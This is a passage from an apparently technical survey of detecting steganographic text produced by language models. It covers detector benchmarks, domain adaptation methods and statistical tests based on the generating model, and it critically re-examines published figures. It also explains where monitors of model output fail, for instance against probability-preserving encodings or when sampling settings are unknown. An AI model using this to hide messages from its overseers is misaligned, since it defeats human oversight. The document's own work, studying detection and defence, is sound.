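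The design still matters because most of the field uses a similar one, including the same three kinds of text. Only five of the 60 detectors that Yan and colleagues surveyed in 2026 could be built on a large language model.

Bai and colleagues trained separate copies of GPT-2 on tweets, film reviews and news. Each copy then generated stego text using arithmetic coding, Huffman coding and adaptive dynamic grouping (ADG) separately, giving nine sets of 10,000 stego sentences. The covers were 10,000 human-written sentences from each original collection.

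The team turned a language model into a detector by putting each sentence into a prompt with a question about whether it was steganographic, and training the model to write the answer. They hoped the model would detect text that reads oddly to a person, which older detectors often miss. They trained it with LoRA, which freezes the model and adjusts small matrices added alongside it. For Llama, this meant training 4.2 million parameters, compared with the model's own 6.7 billion, and required only one graphics card.

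Before this training, Llama classified about 53% of film reviews correctly and labelled nearly every tweet as stego. The prompt format could also make a large difference. With one minimal prompt that used 0 and 1 as labels, the trained Bloomz detected none of the stego tweets, while Llama still reached 80% accuracy.

### Results on matched data

When the training and test data matched, Llama beat every older neural detector on all nine sets. The table gives accuracy in percent. Half of the sentences carried a hidden message.

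| Corpus | Detector | Arithmetic coding | Huffman coding | ADG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | Llama | 89 | 91 | 89 |
| Film reviews | Best older detector | 74 | 82 | 73 |
| News | Llama | 88 | 90 | 88 |
| News | Best older detector | 71 | 79 | 72 |
| Tweets | Llama | 79 | 82 | 78 |
| Tweets | Best older detector | 68 | 72 | 67 |

Bloomz scored two to five points below Llama. Huffman coding was clearly easier for the older detectors to detect than the other two schemes, as expected, because it distorts the model's probabilities much more. The encoding made much less difference for Llama.

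Tweets were hard for every detector, largely because they are short. Both language models correctly classified less than 80% of sentences under 10 tokens, at least 90% of those over 20 tokens, and all of those over 70 tokens. The detector wrongly flagged the one-word tweet "Yay" as stego.

Tang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Linguistic Steganalysis via LLMs*, retrained the Llama detector on stego text from a different generator. With arithmetic coding, the detector reached 93% on film reviews, 78% on tweets and 95% on news. Tweets were again the hardest. The detector lost most of its lead over older methods. A detector built on BERT, a much smaller language model, did about as well on film reviews and news and three points worse on tweets. A detector's lead therefore depends partly on which generator produced the test data.

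### Changing the encoding or the corpus

Bai and colleagues next tested detectors on encodings and corpora absent from their training data. Llama's performance dropped very little between arithmetic coding and ADG, but it dropped a lot between corpora. Bloomz performed much better than the older detectors when moved from film reviews to news. Transfers involving tweets were among the weakest.

Sentence length and perplexity explain part of this pattern. Perplexity measures how poorly a language model predicts a text. It is the exponential of the average negative log-probability per token, so a perplexity of 250 is equivalent to choosing among 250 equally likely tokens at each step.

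| Corpus | Tokens per cover | Perplexity of covers | Arithmetic coding | Huffman coding | ADG |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 26 | 254 | 262 | 119 | 256 |
| News | 23 | 254 | 242 | 110 | 249 |
| Tweets | 11 | 946 | 1,016 | 635 | 1,100 |

Within each corpus, arithmetic coding and ADG produce text of similar perplexity, so a detector for one unsurprisingly works on the other. Huffman coding makes the text more predictable than human writing.

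The differences between corpora are far larger. An ordinary tweet has more than three times the perplexity of a film review with a hidden message. A detector that has learned from film reviews to flag disjointed text will therefore flag many ordinary tweets. Bai and colleagues similarly suggest that some text classed as steganographic among film reviews may not be classed that way among tweets.

This can't be the whole explanation, because film reviews and news are close on both measures, yet detection still gets worse when a detector moves between them. (Elsewhere the paper gives perplexities of 1,060 and 958 for these two corpora, which contradicts the table but also puts them close together.) The corpora also differ in topic and vocabulary. Each had its own copy of GPT-2, so a change of corpus changed both the people who wrote the covers and the model that generated the stego text. Part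 of the drop on tweets arises because they are hard to classify even without a mismatch; a matched Llama gets about a fifth of them wrong.

### A general detector

Bai and colleagues built a general detector using a small version of the holistic strategy from image steganalysis. They trained Llama on 10,000 film reviews with arithmetic coding and 5,000 tweets with Huffman coding, plus equal numbers of human-written reviews and tweets. The training data contained no news and no ADG. They tested the detector on 1,000 clean sentences from each corpus and about 1,000 stego sentences for each encoding.

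With the same settings, the detector flagged 53 of the 1,000 clean film reviews and 124 of the 1,000 clean news sentences, which are false-positive rates of about 5% and 12%. The gap is too large to be chance in samples of this size.

The matched Llama detectors help check whether the higher rate arose because the detector had never seen news. Their false-positive rates can be calculated from the published accuracy and recall (the share of stego texts found). The ranges below cover the three encodings.

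| Corpus | Clean text flagged, matched detectors | Clean text flagged, general detector | Stego text missed, matched detectors | Stego text missed, general detector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 10–13% | 5% | 8–12% | 7–16% |
| News | 10–14% | 12% | 10–11% | 24–33% |
| Tweets | 19–25% | 22% | 16–18% | 18–23% |

The general detector flagged clean news about as often as detectors trained on news did, so false alarms alone would not have revealed the mismatch. But it missed at least twice as many stego news sentences as they did. Its regret on news, the error that mismatch adds, was about 7 percentage points for arithmetic coding and ADG and 13 for Huffman coding.

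The film figure is unusual because the general detector raised fewer false alarms on film reviews than detectors trained only on them. It may overstate the general detector's performance, since each film set contained 10,000 sentences, the training data used 10,000, and Bai and colleagues don't say whether they kept the test sentences out of training.

The detector also flagged 3.3% of clean text from Aclimdb, whose name matches a standard set of film reviews, and 22.5% from a collection called Commonsense. It had not trained on either collection, but it had trained on tweets and still flagged 21.7% of clean ones, so training on a source did not guarantee a low false-positive rate.

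These rates would be a serious problem in use. Suppose one news sentence in 1,000 carries a message hidden with arithmetic coding. Out of 10,000 sentences, the general detector would find about 7 of the 10 stego sentences and raise about 1,240 false alarms. On film reviews with stego sentences at the same rate, it would find 9 and raise about 530 false alarms. The detector also answers in words, so users could apply a stricter threshold only by reading the probabilities the model assigns to its possible answers.

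Bai and colleagues emphasise that the general detector usually beat older detectors trained on the test corpus itself. It did, but the reported margins are somewhat inflated. For the three main corpora, almost all the scores listed for the "best" older method come from TS-CSW, which was not the best on any of the nine sets. Compared with the actual best older scores on news, the general detector was about 10 points ahead on arithmetic coding and ADG, and 2 points behind on Huffman coding.

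### Detecting the message or the machine

All of these results have a more basic problem. People wrote every cover and GPT-2 wrote every stego text, so a detector could score well by recognising GPT-2's writing without responding to the hidden message. Yan and colleagues describe this pairing as the usual one in the field, where the covers are sentences from a collection and the stego texts are a model's continuations of their opening words.

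The results for ADG suggest that Llama was indeed recognising machine writing. Yan and Murawaki ran ADG on GPT-2 and measured an average divergence from the model's own probabilities of 0.00016 bits per token. The ADG film sentences averaged 28 tokens, over which this adds up to about 0.0045 bits. Pinsker's inequality turns a divergence into a limit on the total variation distance d:

d ≤ √(½ · ln 2 · 0.0045) ≈ 0.04

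When half of the texts carry a message, no detector's accuracy can exceed 50% + d/2, which is about 52% here. Llama's accuracy was 89%, so it must have detected something other than the encoding, unless ADG distorted the probabilities far more in this experiment than in Yan and Murawaki's. That is possible, since the settings may have differed, but even the much larger divergence of 0.033 that Zhang and colleagues measured would limit accuracy to about 84%.

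Discop gives an even clearer sign because it leaves the model's probabilities unchanged. *Provably Robust and Secure Steganography in Asymmetric Resource Scenario* (2024), by several of the same researchers, lists it as one of only two practical schemes that meet the cryptographers' standard of security. The general detector nevertheless flagged 76% of film reviews written with Discop. If the scheme works as proved, those texts are statistically the same as ordinary samples from the same GPT-2 under the same prompt and settings. The detector should therefore flag about 76% of ordinary samples too, compared with 5% of human reviews. An older detector trained on Discop text reached 76% accuracy, which would be impossible if the covers had come from the same model.

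Huffman coding is a less clear case. It distorts the probabilities enough for a detector to find, so the older detectors' better scores on it may well reflect the encoding. But its text stands out partly because it is more predictable than human writing, and a model sampling at a low temperature with no hidden message also produces predictable text. Tests with human covers can't show whether a detector has learned to recognise the encoding or only predictable model text.

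The missing control is unmodified output from the same model. An experimenter would take the GPT-2 copy that wrote the stego text, give it the same prompts and sampling settings, and let it write texts of the same length with ordinary randomness. The detector would then face three groups:

- human text
- honest samples from the model
- stego text from the model

The detector is detecting the encoding if it flags the stego text and passes the honest samples, but only the model if it flags both equally often. The honest samples should also go into training as covers, since training only on human covers does not require a detector to distinguish stego text from ordinary model output. *STEGOGUARD-LM* (2026) notes that success at telling human from machine text does not establish success at telling encoded from unmodified output of one model.

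Yan and Murawaki used covers of this kind, generating 5,000 pairs of honest and stego texts with each of three language models. They matched the lengths within each pair and fine-tuned BERT and its successor RoBERTa to tell the two kinds apart. Against two schemes that preserve the model's probabilities, accuracy was between 47.6% and 52.6%, about the same as guessing. Theory predicts this for such schemes, so the test shows that the control removes the unwanted cue. It doesn't show how well the same detectors would do against Huffman or arithmetic coding. A later evaluation with covers from the same model addresses that question.

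The confound also changes what the transfer results mean. A detector that only recognised GPT-2's writing would lose little between arithmetic coding and ADG, because both schemes produce text close to the same GPT-2's ordinary output. It would lose more between corpora, where both the human writing and the copy of GPT-2 change. Bai and colleagues found this pattern. Llama's easy transfer between the two encodings is therefore no evidence that it would recognise a new encoding in text from a model whose ordinary output it already treats as clean. The losses between corpora may likewise reflect a failure to recognise machine writing in an unfamiliar setting.

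Results on newer stego text are hard to interpret for the same reason. When Tang and colleagues trained the Llama detector on text from a scheme that used a modern language model fine-tuned on GPT-4's writing, its accuracy was only 64% to 74%. The messages may have been better hidden, or the text may have looked less like machine writing. Tang and colleagues don't say where the covers for this test came from, so either explanation is possible.

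Human covers are sometimes the right choice. Yan and colleagues call it unrealistic to judge security only against a model's own output, because a message has to pass as normal wherever it is sent. A detector of machine writing is useful to Eve on a forum where only people write, but it would be of little use on a channel full of AI text with no hidden messages. A monitor that checks a language model's outputs always works on the second kind of channel. None of the false-positive rates in this experiment apply to it, because Bai and colleagues measured all of them on human writing.

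## Adapting a trained text detector to a new corpus

Bai and colleagues trained their general detector on two corpora at once, which requires labelled stego text from both. Most other work on mismatch in text uses domain adaptation, which requires labelled texts from one corpus, the source, and only unlabelled texts from a second, the target. Domain generalization allows no target texts at all before the detector goes into use.

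The methods differ mainly in how they treat a text's representation, the list of numbers (768 in BERT-base) that a network computes from the text before a small classifier labels it. A new corpus tends to shift these representations, so the classifier's boundary between cover and stego text may be in the wrong place.

### Making two corpora look alike

Xue and colleagues published the first of these methods, MDA, in 2022. It trains the network to give source and target texts similar representations, and it measures how far apart they are by the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD). Take a similarity function k that is close to 1 for two texts with nearly the same representation and close to 0 for two very different ones. Then

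MMD² = average k(source, source) + average k(target, target) − 2 · average k(source, target)

The maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) compares the average similarity of text pairs within each corpus with that of pairs drawn across the source and target corpora. If the two corpora have the same distribution, these averages are equal and the MMD is zero. Training minimizes the classification error on the labelled source texts plus a multiple of the MMD. The target texts need no labels, because the MMD doesn't use any.

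SANet, introduced in *Adaptive Domain-Invariant Feature Extraction for Cross-Domain Linguistic Steganalysis* (2024), extends this by adding a second measure of distance, CORAL, which compares how the features vary together in each corpus. It also adds a small network that weights each feature according to how much the two corpora differ. The aim is to align the corpora without losing the weak noise that embedding adds.

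Luo, Yang and colleagues (2024) warn of that loss in *Pseudo-label Based Domain Adaptation for Zero-Shot Text Steganalysis*, arguing that a detector pushed too hard towards features common to both corpora may discard features it needs. Zhang, Wen and colleagues similarly argue in *Domain Adaptational Steganographic Text Detection Using Few-Shot Adversary-Refinement Framework* that alignment draws texts of the same kind together but also moves different kinds closer to each other. Their method uses a few labelled examples to separate the kinds again. When it sorted texts from mixed corpora into three kinds, its accuracy was 71% with one example of each kind and 78% with five, compared with 33% for guessing. However, Eve usually lacks labelled stego text from a new source.

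Alignment can also fail when the source and target contain different proportions of stego text, the same problem that one-sided batches caused for images. Suppose half of the source texts carry a message, as in these experiments, but only 1% of the target texts do. If alignment makes the two corpora indistinguishable to the classifier, it flags half of each, so nearly all of its alarms on the target are false. This failure doesn't show up in the usual benchmarks because their target sets are also half stego text. Liu, Lin and colleagues (2026) report in *FADRW* that the real share on social media is often less than 1%.

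*Class-Aware Adversarial Unsupervised Domain Adaptation for Linguistic Steganalysis* (Yang, Luo and colleagues, 2025) addresses a related failure, in which covers from one corpus align with stego texts from the other. The first stage of its method, CADA, adds a discriminator, a second network trained to identify which corpus a text came from using the text's representation. The detector is trained to make the discriminator fail while still separating covers from stego texts in the source corpus. Another training term measures the distance between the corpora class by class, so that covers align with covers. Because the target corpus has no labels, CADA's second stage estimates them.

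### Training on guessed labels

A guessed label is called a pseudo-label. Luo and colleagues had built a simpler method, PDTS, around the same idea:

1. Train a detector on the labelled source.
2. Let it classify every target text.
3. Keep the texts it is most confident about and treat its answers as correct.
4. Retrain on them, then repeat with a somewhat larger selection.

The selection grows slowly because early guesses are unreliable. Luo and colleagues tested PDTS on tweets, film reviews and news, using a Huffman scheme to embed one to five bits per word. At one bit, PDTS averaged 86.5% accuracy over the six possible transfers, compared with 84.9% for SANet and 77.3% for MDA. At five bits, all three were less accurate, and PDTS fell to 76.4%.

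The pseudo-labels raised the one-bit average by only about two points, enough to overtake SANet. Without them, the same network averaged 84.4%, slightly below SANet, although it hadn't trained on any target text. The gain was about 6 points from film reviews to news, but only 0.3 points in each transfer to tweets, where accuracy was lowest. The MDA scores may also be imprecise. At one and two bits, all twelve of its accuracies are whole multiples of 1/96, as they would be if MDA had been tested on 96 texts instead of 2,000, and a score from so few texts can easily be off by several points.

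Luo and colleagues also use a validation set to choose the best retrained detector, but they don't say which corpus the set comes from. If it comes from the target corpus, the method uses labels that an analyst wouldn't have in practice.

CADA's second stage works much like PDTS, but it weights each predicted label by the detector's confidence and selects equal numbers of covers and stego texts. Selecting equal numbers keeps either class from dominating the selection, but it does harm when messages are rare. If 10 of 1,000 target texts carry a message and the method picks 100 texts for each class, at least 90 of the texts it selects as stego are clean.

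### Moving the text's representation

REED, by Lei and colleagues, leaves the trained detector as it is and changes each text's representation just before the classifier receives it. It has one version for each setting. For domain adaptation, it averages the representations of 1,000 source texts and 1,000 target texts, and subtracts the difference from every target text:

z′ = z − α(μ_target − μ_source)

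Here z is the text's representation, each μ is an average, and α is the strength of the edit. Lei and colleagues set α to 1, which worked about as well as any other value.

For domain generalization there are no target texts to average. REED uses the source alone to find the direction from the average cover, μ₀, to the average stego text, μ₁. It measures how far along that direction a new text lies and stretches this distance:

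v = (μ₁ − μ₀) / ‖μ₁ − μ₀‖

S = (z − μ₀) · v

z′ = z + λSv

An example with two numbers per text shows what each edit does. Suppose source covers average (0, 0) and source stego texts average (3, 4). The distance between these averages is 5, so v = (0.6, 0.8), and a text at (x, y) has S = 0.6x + 0.8y. The classifier flags texts with S above 2.5, halfway between the scores of the two averages.

Suppose a change of corpus moves every text by (3, 2). The average target cover then lies at (3, 2), where S = 3.4, and the classifier wrongly flags it. If half of the texts in each corpus carry messages, the source average is (1.5, 2) and the target average is (4.5, 4). The difference is (3, 2), and subtracting it from every target text moves the average cover back to (0, 0) and the average stego text back to (3, 4), so the classifier works again.

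If only 1% of the target texts carry messages, the difference shrinks to (1.53, 0.04). The average cover then moves to (1.47, 1.96), where S = 2.45. This is almost at the threshold, as with the one-sided batch of images.

The next table applies the stretch, with λ = 0.5, to three texts in the same space.

| Text | Position | S | Position after editing | S after editing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stego text that the classifier misses | (1, 2) | 2.2 | (1.66, 2.88) | 3.3 |
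| Cover that the classifier passes | (2, 1) | 2.0 | (2.6, 1.8) | 3.0 |
| Average cover in the shifted corpus | (3, 2) | 3.4 | (4.02, 3.36) | 5.1 |

The classifier now detects the stego text, but it also flags the cover in the second row. The cover from the shifted corpus, which it had already flagged wrongly, moves further above the threshold. Every S grows by the same factor, 1 + λ, so in this example the edit has the same effect as lowering the alarm threshold from 2.5 to 1.67, and it can't change how the detector ranks the texts. A real classifier also uses other directions in the space. Stretching gives the cover-to-stego direction more weight relative to those, which can change the ranking.

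### Thirty transfers

Lei and colleagues ran thirty tests of each of these methods, combining five encoding schemes (arithmetic coding, Huffman coding, ADG, Meteor and iMEC) with all six transfers between tweets, film reviews and news. Every training set had 10,000 covers and 10,000 stego texts, and every test set had 1,000 of each. Small recurrent networks generated the stego texts for the first three schemes, and GPT-2 generated them for Meteor and iMEC. People wrote all the covers, so the scores again reflect traces of machine writing as well as traces of the hidden message.

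| Detector | Target texts it uses | Accuracy | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SANet | Unlabelled, in training | 69.3% | 67.9 |
| SANet, offset subtracted | Unlabelled, in training and editing | 70.9% | 70.5 |
| CADA | Unlabelled, in training | 63.9% | 63.5 |
| CADA, offset subtracted | Unlabelled, in training and editing | 69.5% | 69.1 |
| Plain BERT | None | 70.7% | 66.1 |
| BERT, entropy minimization | Unlabelled, during use | 59.4% | 41.4 |
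| BERT, stretched | None | 71.9% | 73.4 |

Plain BERT trained only on source texts was more accurate than either SANet or CADA, both of which trained on target texts, so access to target texts brought no visible advantage. The comparison isn't perfectly fair, since the networks differ and Lei and colleagues ran the competing methods themselves.

Subtracting the offset helped CADA most, raising its accuracy on ADG from 53%, close to guessing, to 66%. Shifting all target texts by the same amount can't separate covers from stego texts that were mixed together, so CADA's representations must already have separated the two, with the decision boundary in the wrong place. The subtraction sometimes lowered accuracy, by almost one point for SANet on Huffman text and by more than five points for CADA when it was transferred from film reviews to news with arithmetic coding.

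### Certainty without correctness

Entropy minimization did far worse than everything else in the table. Wu and colleagues brought it to text steganalysis in 2024 with a method called TTALS, which adjusts the detector while it is in use. If p is the detector's probability that a text carries a message, the entropy of the prediction is

H = −p · ln p − (1 − p) · ln(1 − p)

The entropy of the detector's prediction peaks at 0.69 nats when it rates cover and stego as equally likely, and falls to zero when it is certain. After each batch of texts, a training step updates the network to lower the average entropy. If covers and stego texts form separate clusters, making the detector more certain should move its boundary into the gap between them.

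However, a confident wrong prediction has the same low entropy as a confident right one. Let p be the detector's probability that a text contains a hidden message, and let z be the log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)), which is negative when the detector leans towards clean. Lowering the prediction's entropy pushes z away from zero with a strength of z · p(1 − p). Suppose eight texts in a batch have z = −1 and two have z = +1, so each push has a size of about 0.20. If the training step can only shift all ten scores together, the net push is (2 − 8)/10 × 0.20, or about −0.12. All ten scores fall, and once the two positive ones drop below zero, all ten pushes are negative.

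*CAMA* (2026), a paper on image classifiers, proves a general result about that last stage. If every item in a batch has the same top class, the average probability of that class is at least exp(−L), where L is the average entropy. An entropy of 0.10 therefore means an average probability of at least 0.90, and 0.01 means at least 0.99. *Entropy Minimization without Model Collapse* (2026) links biased predictions to the same kind of collapse in medical imaging. In *ZeroSiam*, Chen, Niu and colleagues (2026) warn that the method can drive all predictions to one dominant class.

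When Lei and colleagues added one entropy-minimizing step per batch to plain BERT, accuracy fell in 27 of the 30 tests as the detectors collapsed toward giving every text the same label. With Huffman coding, a detector moved from news to film reviews caught 53% of stego texts and flagged 4% of covers before the change, but afterwards it caught about 3% and flagged almost no covers. (These rates, and others below, follow from the published accuracy and F1.) With ADG, a detector moved from news to tweets collapsed in the other direction, flagging 98% of stego texts and 82% of covers. It had flagged slightly less than half of all the texts beforehand, so the label that is more common at the start doesn't always decide the direction.

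These results are evidence against adding entropy minimization to a detector already trained on another corpus. They are weaker evidence against TTALS, which starts from a general language model that hasn't been trained on a source corpus.

### News as a training corpus

The plain BERT results also include one of the clearest cases in text of transfer working better in one direction than the other. With arithmetic coding, the detector scored 82.90% when moved from film reviews to news, but 50.10%, with an F1 of 20.95, when moved from news to film reviews.

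An accuracy of 50% could come from flagging everything, flagging nothing or something in between. Because each test set has equal numbers of covers and stego texts, the accuracy A and the F1 score F (both as fractions) determine the share t of stego texts caught and the share f of covers flagged:

t = F · (1 − A) / (1 − F) = 0.2095 × 0.499 / 0.7905 ≈ 0.13

f = t + 1 − 2A = 0.132 + 1 − 1.002 ≈ 0.13

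The detector trained on news flagged 13% of film reviews with a hidden message and 13% of those without one, so its flags did not help identify which reviews had messages. The detector trained on film reviews did better on news, flagging 76% of the texts with a hidden message and 10% of those without one.

Neither Lei and colleagues nor Luo and colleagues report the error of a detector trained and tested on the same corpus, so regret can't be computed. The gap between 82.90% and 50.10% could arise because film reviews are hard for every detector, but this is unlikely, since a detector trained on tweets reached 79.45% accuracy on the same film reviews, an error of about 21%. Assuming a detector trained on film reviews would do at least as well, the regret of moving from news to film reviews is at least 29 points (49.9 − 20.6). The regret of moving from film reviews to news is at most 17 points,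 because the total error was only 17%. Under that assumption, transfer between the two corpora is asymmetric even after allowing for the difficulty of film reviews.

Tweets were a much better training corpus for film reviews than news was, even though news is more like film reviews in length and perplexity. The usual account, based on similarity between corpora, doesn't predict this. Luo and colleagues rely on that account when they attribute good transfers between film reviews and news to the likeness of the two corpora.

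Length may explain part of this. In the news corpus, texts written with arithmetic coding averaged 15 words and covers averaged 19, so a detector could have learned to flag short texts. It would then pass film reviews of both kinds, which averaged 18 to 19 words. But tweets are much shorter than either news texts or reviews, and the same detector flagged only 16% of stego tweets and 6% of clean ones, so it must also have learned something else that the published figures don't show.

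An analyst can't rank training corpora once and reuse the ranking for another steganographic scheme or detector. With Huffman coding, news becomes a better source than film reviews: detection scored 74.4% from news to film reviews and 69.1% in reverse. With iMEC, tweets were the worst corpus to train on. The detector matters too. In tests by Luo and colleagues, MDA did 8 to 17 points better from film reviews to news than in reverse at every message density, while for SANet and PDTS the two directions differed by no more than two points.

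### More messages found, more clean text flagged

Across the thirty tests, stretching raised BERT's average accuracy only from 70.73% to 71.87%, but raised its average F1 from 66.06% to 73.36%. Lei and colleagues emphasise the F1 gain, which they interpret as a better balance between the two classes. F1 needs careful reading here, because on a test set that is half stego text, a program that flags every text gets an F1 of 66.7%, slightly more than plain BERT's.

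The same formulas show where the gain came from. The next table averages the rates over the six transfers for each scheme.

| Scheme | λ | Stego text caught, before → after | Covers flagged, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic coding | 5.0 | 51% → 73% | 11% → 24% |
| Huffman coding | 2.4 | 49% → 78% | 8% → 24% |
| ADG | 0.4 | 55% → 80% | 16% → 41% |
| Meteor | 0.2 | 81% → 93% | 27% → 45% |
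| iMEC | 0.1 | 71% → 75% | 37% → 47% |

Overall, the share of stego texts caught rose from 61% to 80%, and the false-positive rate rose from 20% to 36%. Lowering the alarm threshold would have much the same effect. On balanced data, accuracy rose by 5 points for arithmetic coding and 6 for Huffman coding, barely changed for ADG, and fell by about 3 points for Meteor and iMEC. A fair comparison would lower plain BERT's threshold too, or report AUROC, which doesn't depend on the threshold, but Lei and colleagues do neither.

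The trade-off looks worse when hidden messages are rare. If 100 of 10,000 texts carry a message, plain BERT at its average rates would find 61 of them and raise about 1,970 false alarms. After stretching, it would find 80 and raise about 3,590, so the share of alarms that are correct would fall from 3.0% to 2.2%.

Lei and colleagues suggest that stretching fails on iMEC because the scheme keeps stego text so close to covers that the source's cover-to-stego direction mostly reflects peculiarities of the source corpus. This is plausible, but the iMEC figures are too odd to test it. A stretch of 10% should change few labels, yet in the transfer from film reviews to news, the share of stego texts flagged fell from 85% to 51% with stretching. Stretching can make a text look more like a cover only if the text already lies on the far side of the average source cover from the stego texts. A third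 of the stego texts can hardly have been there if the classifier was flagging them before. Differences between training runs may have affected the results. Another iMEC entry, for SANet with the offset subtracted, is impossible, since its accuracy of 70.65% and F1 of 79.22 would mean that the detector caught 112% of the stego texts.

### What the analyst must already know

The editing strength λ ranges from 0.1 for iMEC to 5.0 for arithmetic coding. Lei and colleagues searched values from 0 to 10 and fixed one for each scheme, but don't say which texts they used to compare the values. An analyst copying this procedure has to know how the sender encodes messages. Lei and colleagues acknowledge that choosing λ without any target data is an open problem, so the best result in the comparison depends somewhat on outside knowledge.

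The experiments also assume that the scheme is known, since each detector was trained and tested on the same one. Message density stayed roughly constant within each scheme, while the corpus changed. Because each corpus had its own generator, the tests measure cover-source mismatch together with some change in the generator. They do not estimate how a detector would perform on a new scheme.

As with images, adaptation needs a batch of material from a single source. REED averaged 1,000 target texts, half with hidden messages, and PDTS and CADA retrain on the texts they collect, so the old detector still has to classify the first texts from a new source. Even without a mismatch, training is much harder when few texts contain hidden messages. Liu and colleagues trained detectors on three social media platforms with less than 1% stego text and tested them on the same platforms. Against ADG, the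 best of five training methods on each platform reached an F1 of only 19 to 23.

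## Statistical tests that need the generating model, its prompt and its settings

Trained detectors learn what ordinary text looks like from examples, but an analyst who has the language model that wrote a text can calculate this from the model. The analyst gives the model the same prompt and the text so far, reads off the probability of every possible next token, and compares these probabilities with the token that came next. A single unlikely token proves nothing, but over hundreds of tokens ordinary sampling produces a pattern that the analyst can predict. The calculation requires the right model, prompt and settings, though not a batch of texts from a new corpus, and a mistake in any of these three can look like a hidden message.

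An early version of the idea used only perplexity. In *Exploiting Language Model for Efficient Linguistic Steganalysis*, Yi, Wu and colleagues (2021) trained a recurrent network on film reviews, generated stego texts with it, and measured how well the same network predicted 1,000 of those texts and 1,000 reviews written by people. A threshold on perplexity separated most of them. A network trained on 10,000 ordinary reviews also gave clearly different results for the two groups, but one with random weights did not, so an approximate copy of the generator was enough. Because people wrote the covers, though, machine writing may explain part of the difference. Yi and colleagues noted that analysts usually lack the generating model, so they used the finding only to pre-train an ordinary classifier on covers. On film reviews with one Huffman-coded bit per word, this raised accuracy from 94.7%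 to 96.4%.

### Four numbers for each token

Newer tests record more about each token. Fleshman (2026), in *STEALTH*, used four quantities:

- the log-probability that the model gave to the token
- the token's rank in the model's list, from most to least likely
- the entropy of the model's distribution at that step, which measures how open the choice was
- the probability integral transform (PIT), which turns the token into a number between 0 and 1

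Log-probability and entropy are interpreted together. A low-probability token is suspicious where the model gave another token nearly all the probability, but ordinary where hundreds of tokens were plausible. When tokens are sampled directly from the model's distribution Q, −ln Q(token) equals the entropy of Q on average.

To compute the PIT, lay the vocabulary along a line from 0 to 1, so that each token takes up a length equal to its probability. When a token appears, pick a random point within its segment:

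u = F(x) + v · Q(x)

Here Q(x) is the token's probability, F(x) is the total probability of the tokens to its left, and v is a random number between 0 and 1. Ordinary sampling from Q lands in each segment in proportion to its length, so u is equally likely to fall anywhere on the line. This holds at every step, even as the probabilities change, so the analyst can pool values of u from thousands of contexts and check whether their histogram is flat.

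The histogram is flat only if Q is the right distribution. In the three-token example from the background section, the least likely token has a probability of 0.2 and covers the interval from 0.8 to 1. Huffman coding puts 25% of the values there. Clean text from the second model has 30% there, so its histogram is further from flat than the stego text's.

### Clean text under the wrong reference

An analyst who knows both the model and the encoding scheme can use the more powerful test from the three-token example, which sums ln(S/Q) over the text, where S is the encoding's distribution and Q is the assumed cover source's distribution. If covers come from Q, no other test detects more stego text at the same false-positive rate.

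Now suppose the text is clean but comes from a different source, P. Its expected score per token is

Σ P · ln(S/Q) = Σ P · ln(P/Q) − Σ P · ln(P/S) = KL(P‖Q) − KL(P‖S)

The score is positive whenever the clean text is closer in KL divergence to stego text than to the assumed covers. With the three-token numbers, it is 0.0286 − 0.0073, or about +0.021 nats per token. Over 500 tokens, the total is about +11, so the analyst calculates that this clean text is over 40,000 times more probable as stego text than as an assumed cover. Stego text from the first model averages only about +5 at that length.

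Longer texts usually make a test more reliable. The next table shows how often each of the three kinds of text scores above zero. The figures are illustrative rather than estimates for any real model, and they use a normal approximation and assume that every token is drawn from the same three options.

| Length in tokens | Clean text flagged, first model | Stego text flagged, first model | Clean text flagged, second model |
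|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 24% | 76% | 92% |
| 500 | 5.5% | 94% | 99.9% |
| 2,000 | 0.1% | 99.9% | nearly 100% |

An analyst who checked the test on the first model would see false alarms almost disappear as texts grew longer, even though longer texts from the second model make the wrong result more certain.

The formula also applies to missed messages. If P is instead the distribution of stego text from an unfamiliar source, the score is negative whenever that text is closer to the assumed covers than to the stego text the analyst expected. The test then wrongly classifies the text as cover, and confidence in that result grows as before.

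### Temperature, prompts and hardware

Analysts often don't know the encoding scheme and can only test whether a text fits Q. They then count any departure from Q as evidence of a hidden message, even if different sampling settings caused it.

Suppose a model chooses between two tokens with probabilities of 0.2 and 0.8 at temperature 1. Temperature T raises the odds to the power 1/T, so at T = 0.7 the less likely token's odds fall from 0.25 to about 0.138, and its probability falls to about 0.12. Over 500 such choices, an analyst who assumes temperature 1 expects this token 100 times, with a standard error of √(500 × 0.2 × 0.8) ≈ 8.9. Clean text at temperature 0.7 contains it about 61 times, which is 4.4 standard errors below the expected count. An encoding that rounds 0.2 to 3/16 would produce it about 94 times, only 0.7 standard errors below.

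This example is also an illustration, but it shows roughly how much accuracy an analyst needs. The rounding would produce a deviation of 4.4 standard errors after about 20,000 choices. A clean model at a temperature of about 0.945 gives the token a probability of exactly 3/16, so an analyst using this choice alone could not distinguish the encoding from a small error in the assumed temperature, however much text they had.

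Real text gives the analyst more to work with, because temperature shifts every distribution in a regular way, while rounding pushes some tokens up and others down. With enough text, an analyst could estimate the temperature and then test the deviation that remains. A missing prompt is harder to correct for because no single number describes it. Suppose a hidden instruction asks for British spelling and raises the probability of "colour" from 0.05 to 0.95. To an analyst without the instruction, the first British spelling looks unlikely. Later ones look less unlikely because the model also predicts from the text so far, so a missing prompt probably distorts the test most in short texts.

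A company checking its own model's outputs has the prompts and settings on record, but a forum or messaging service checking other people's texts usually has neither and may not know which model was used.

Even the right model doesn't give exactly the same probabilities on every machine. Computers round as they add long lists of numbers, and different chips add them in different orders. Across six open models, Fleshman found that switching to another type of graphics card changed the token probabilities by 0.8% to 1.4% in total variation distance. Scoring a finished text in a single pass, instead of generating it token by token, had about the same effect on the same card.

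These differences are small, but a careful encoding also leaves only small traces. By Pinsker's inequality, the smallest difference between cards, 0.84%, implies an average divergence of at least 0.0002 bits per token. Yan and Murawaki measured 0.00016 bits for ADG on GPT-2. The comparison is loose because the models differ, but an analyst's own hardware may alter the reference distribution more than ADG alters the distribution of the text. Rounding errors have no consistent direction, so they may largely cancel over a long text.

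Fleshman distinguished comments generated with 64-bit numbers from those generated with 16-bit numbers by comparing how likely their tokens were under two copies of the same model and combining the evidence over many comments. Numerical precision should therefore be part of the definition of a cover source, along with temperature and the prompt.

### Counting very improbable tokens

Cao, Wang and Hu (2026) present a narrower test in *Breaking the "Provable Security"*, published in the Findings of the Association for Computational Linguistics. According to Fleshman, who reimplemented the test, it checks whether an encoding uses too few of a model's most improbable tokens.

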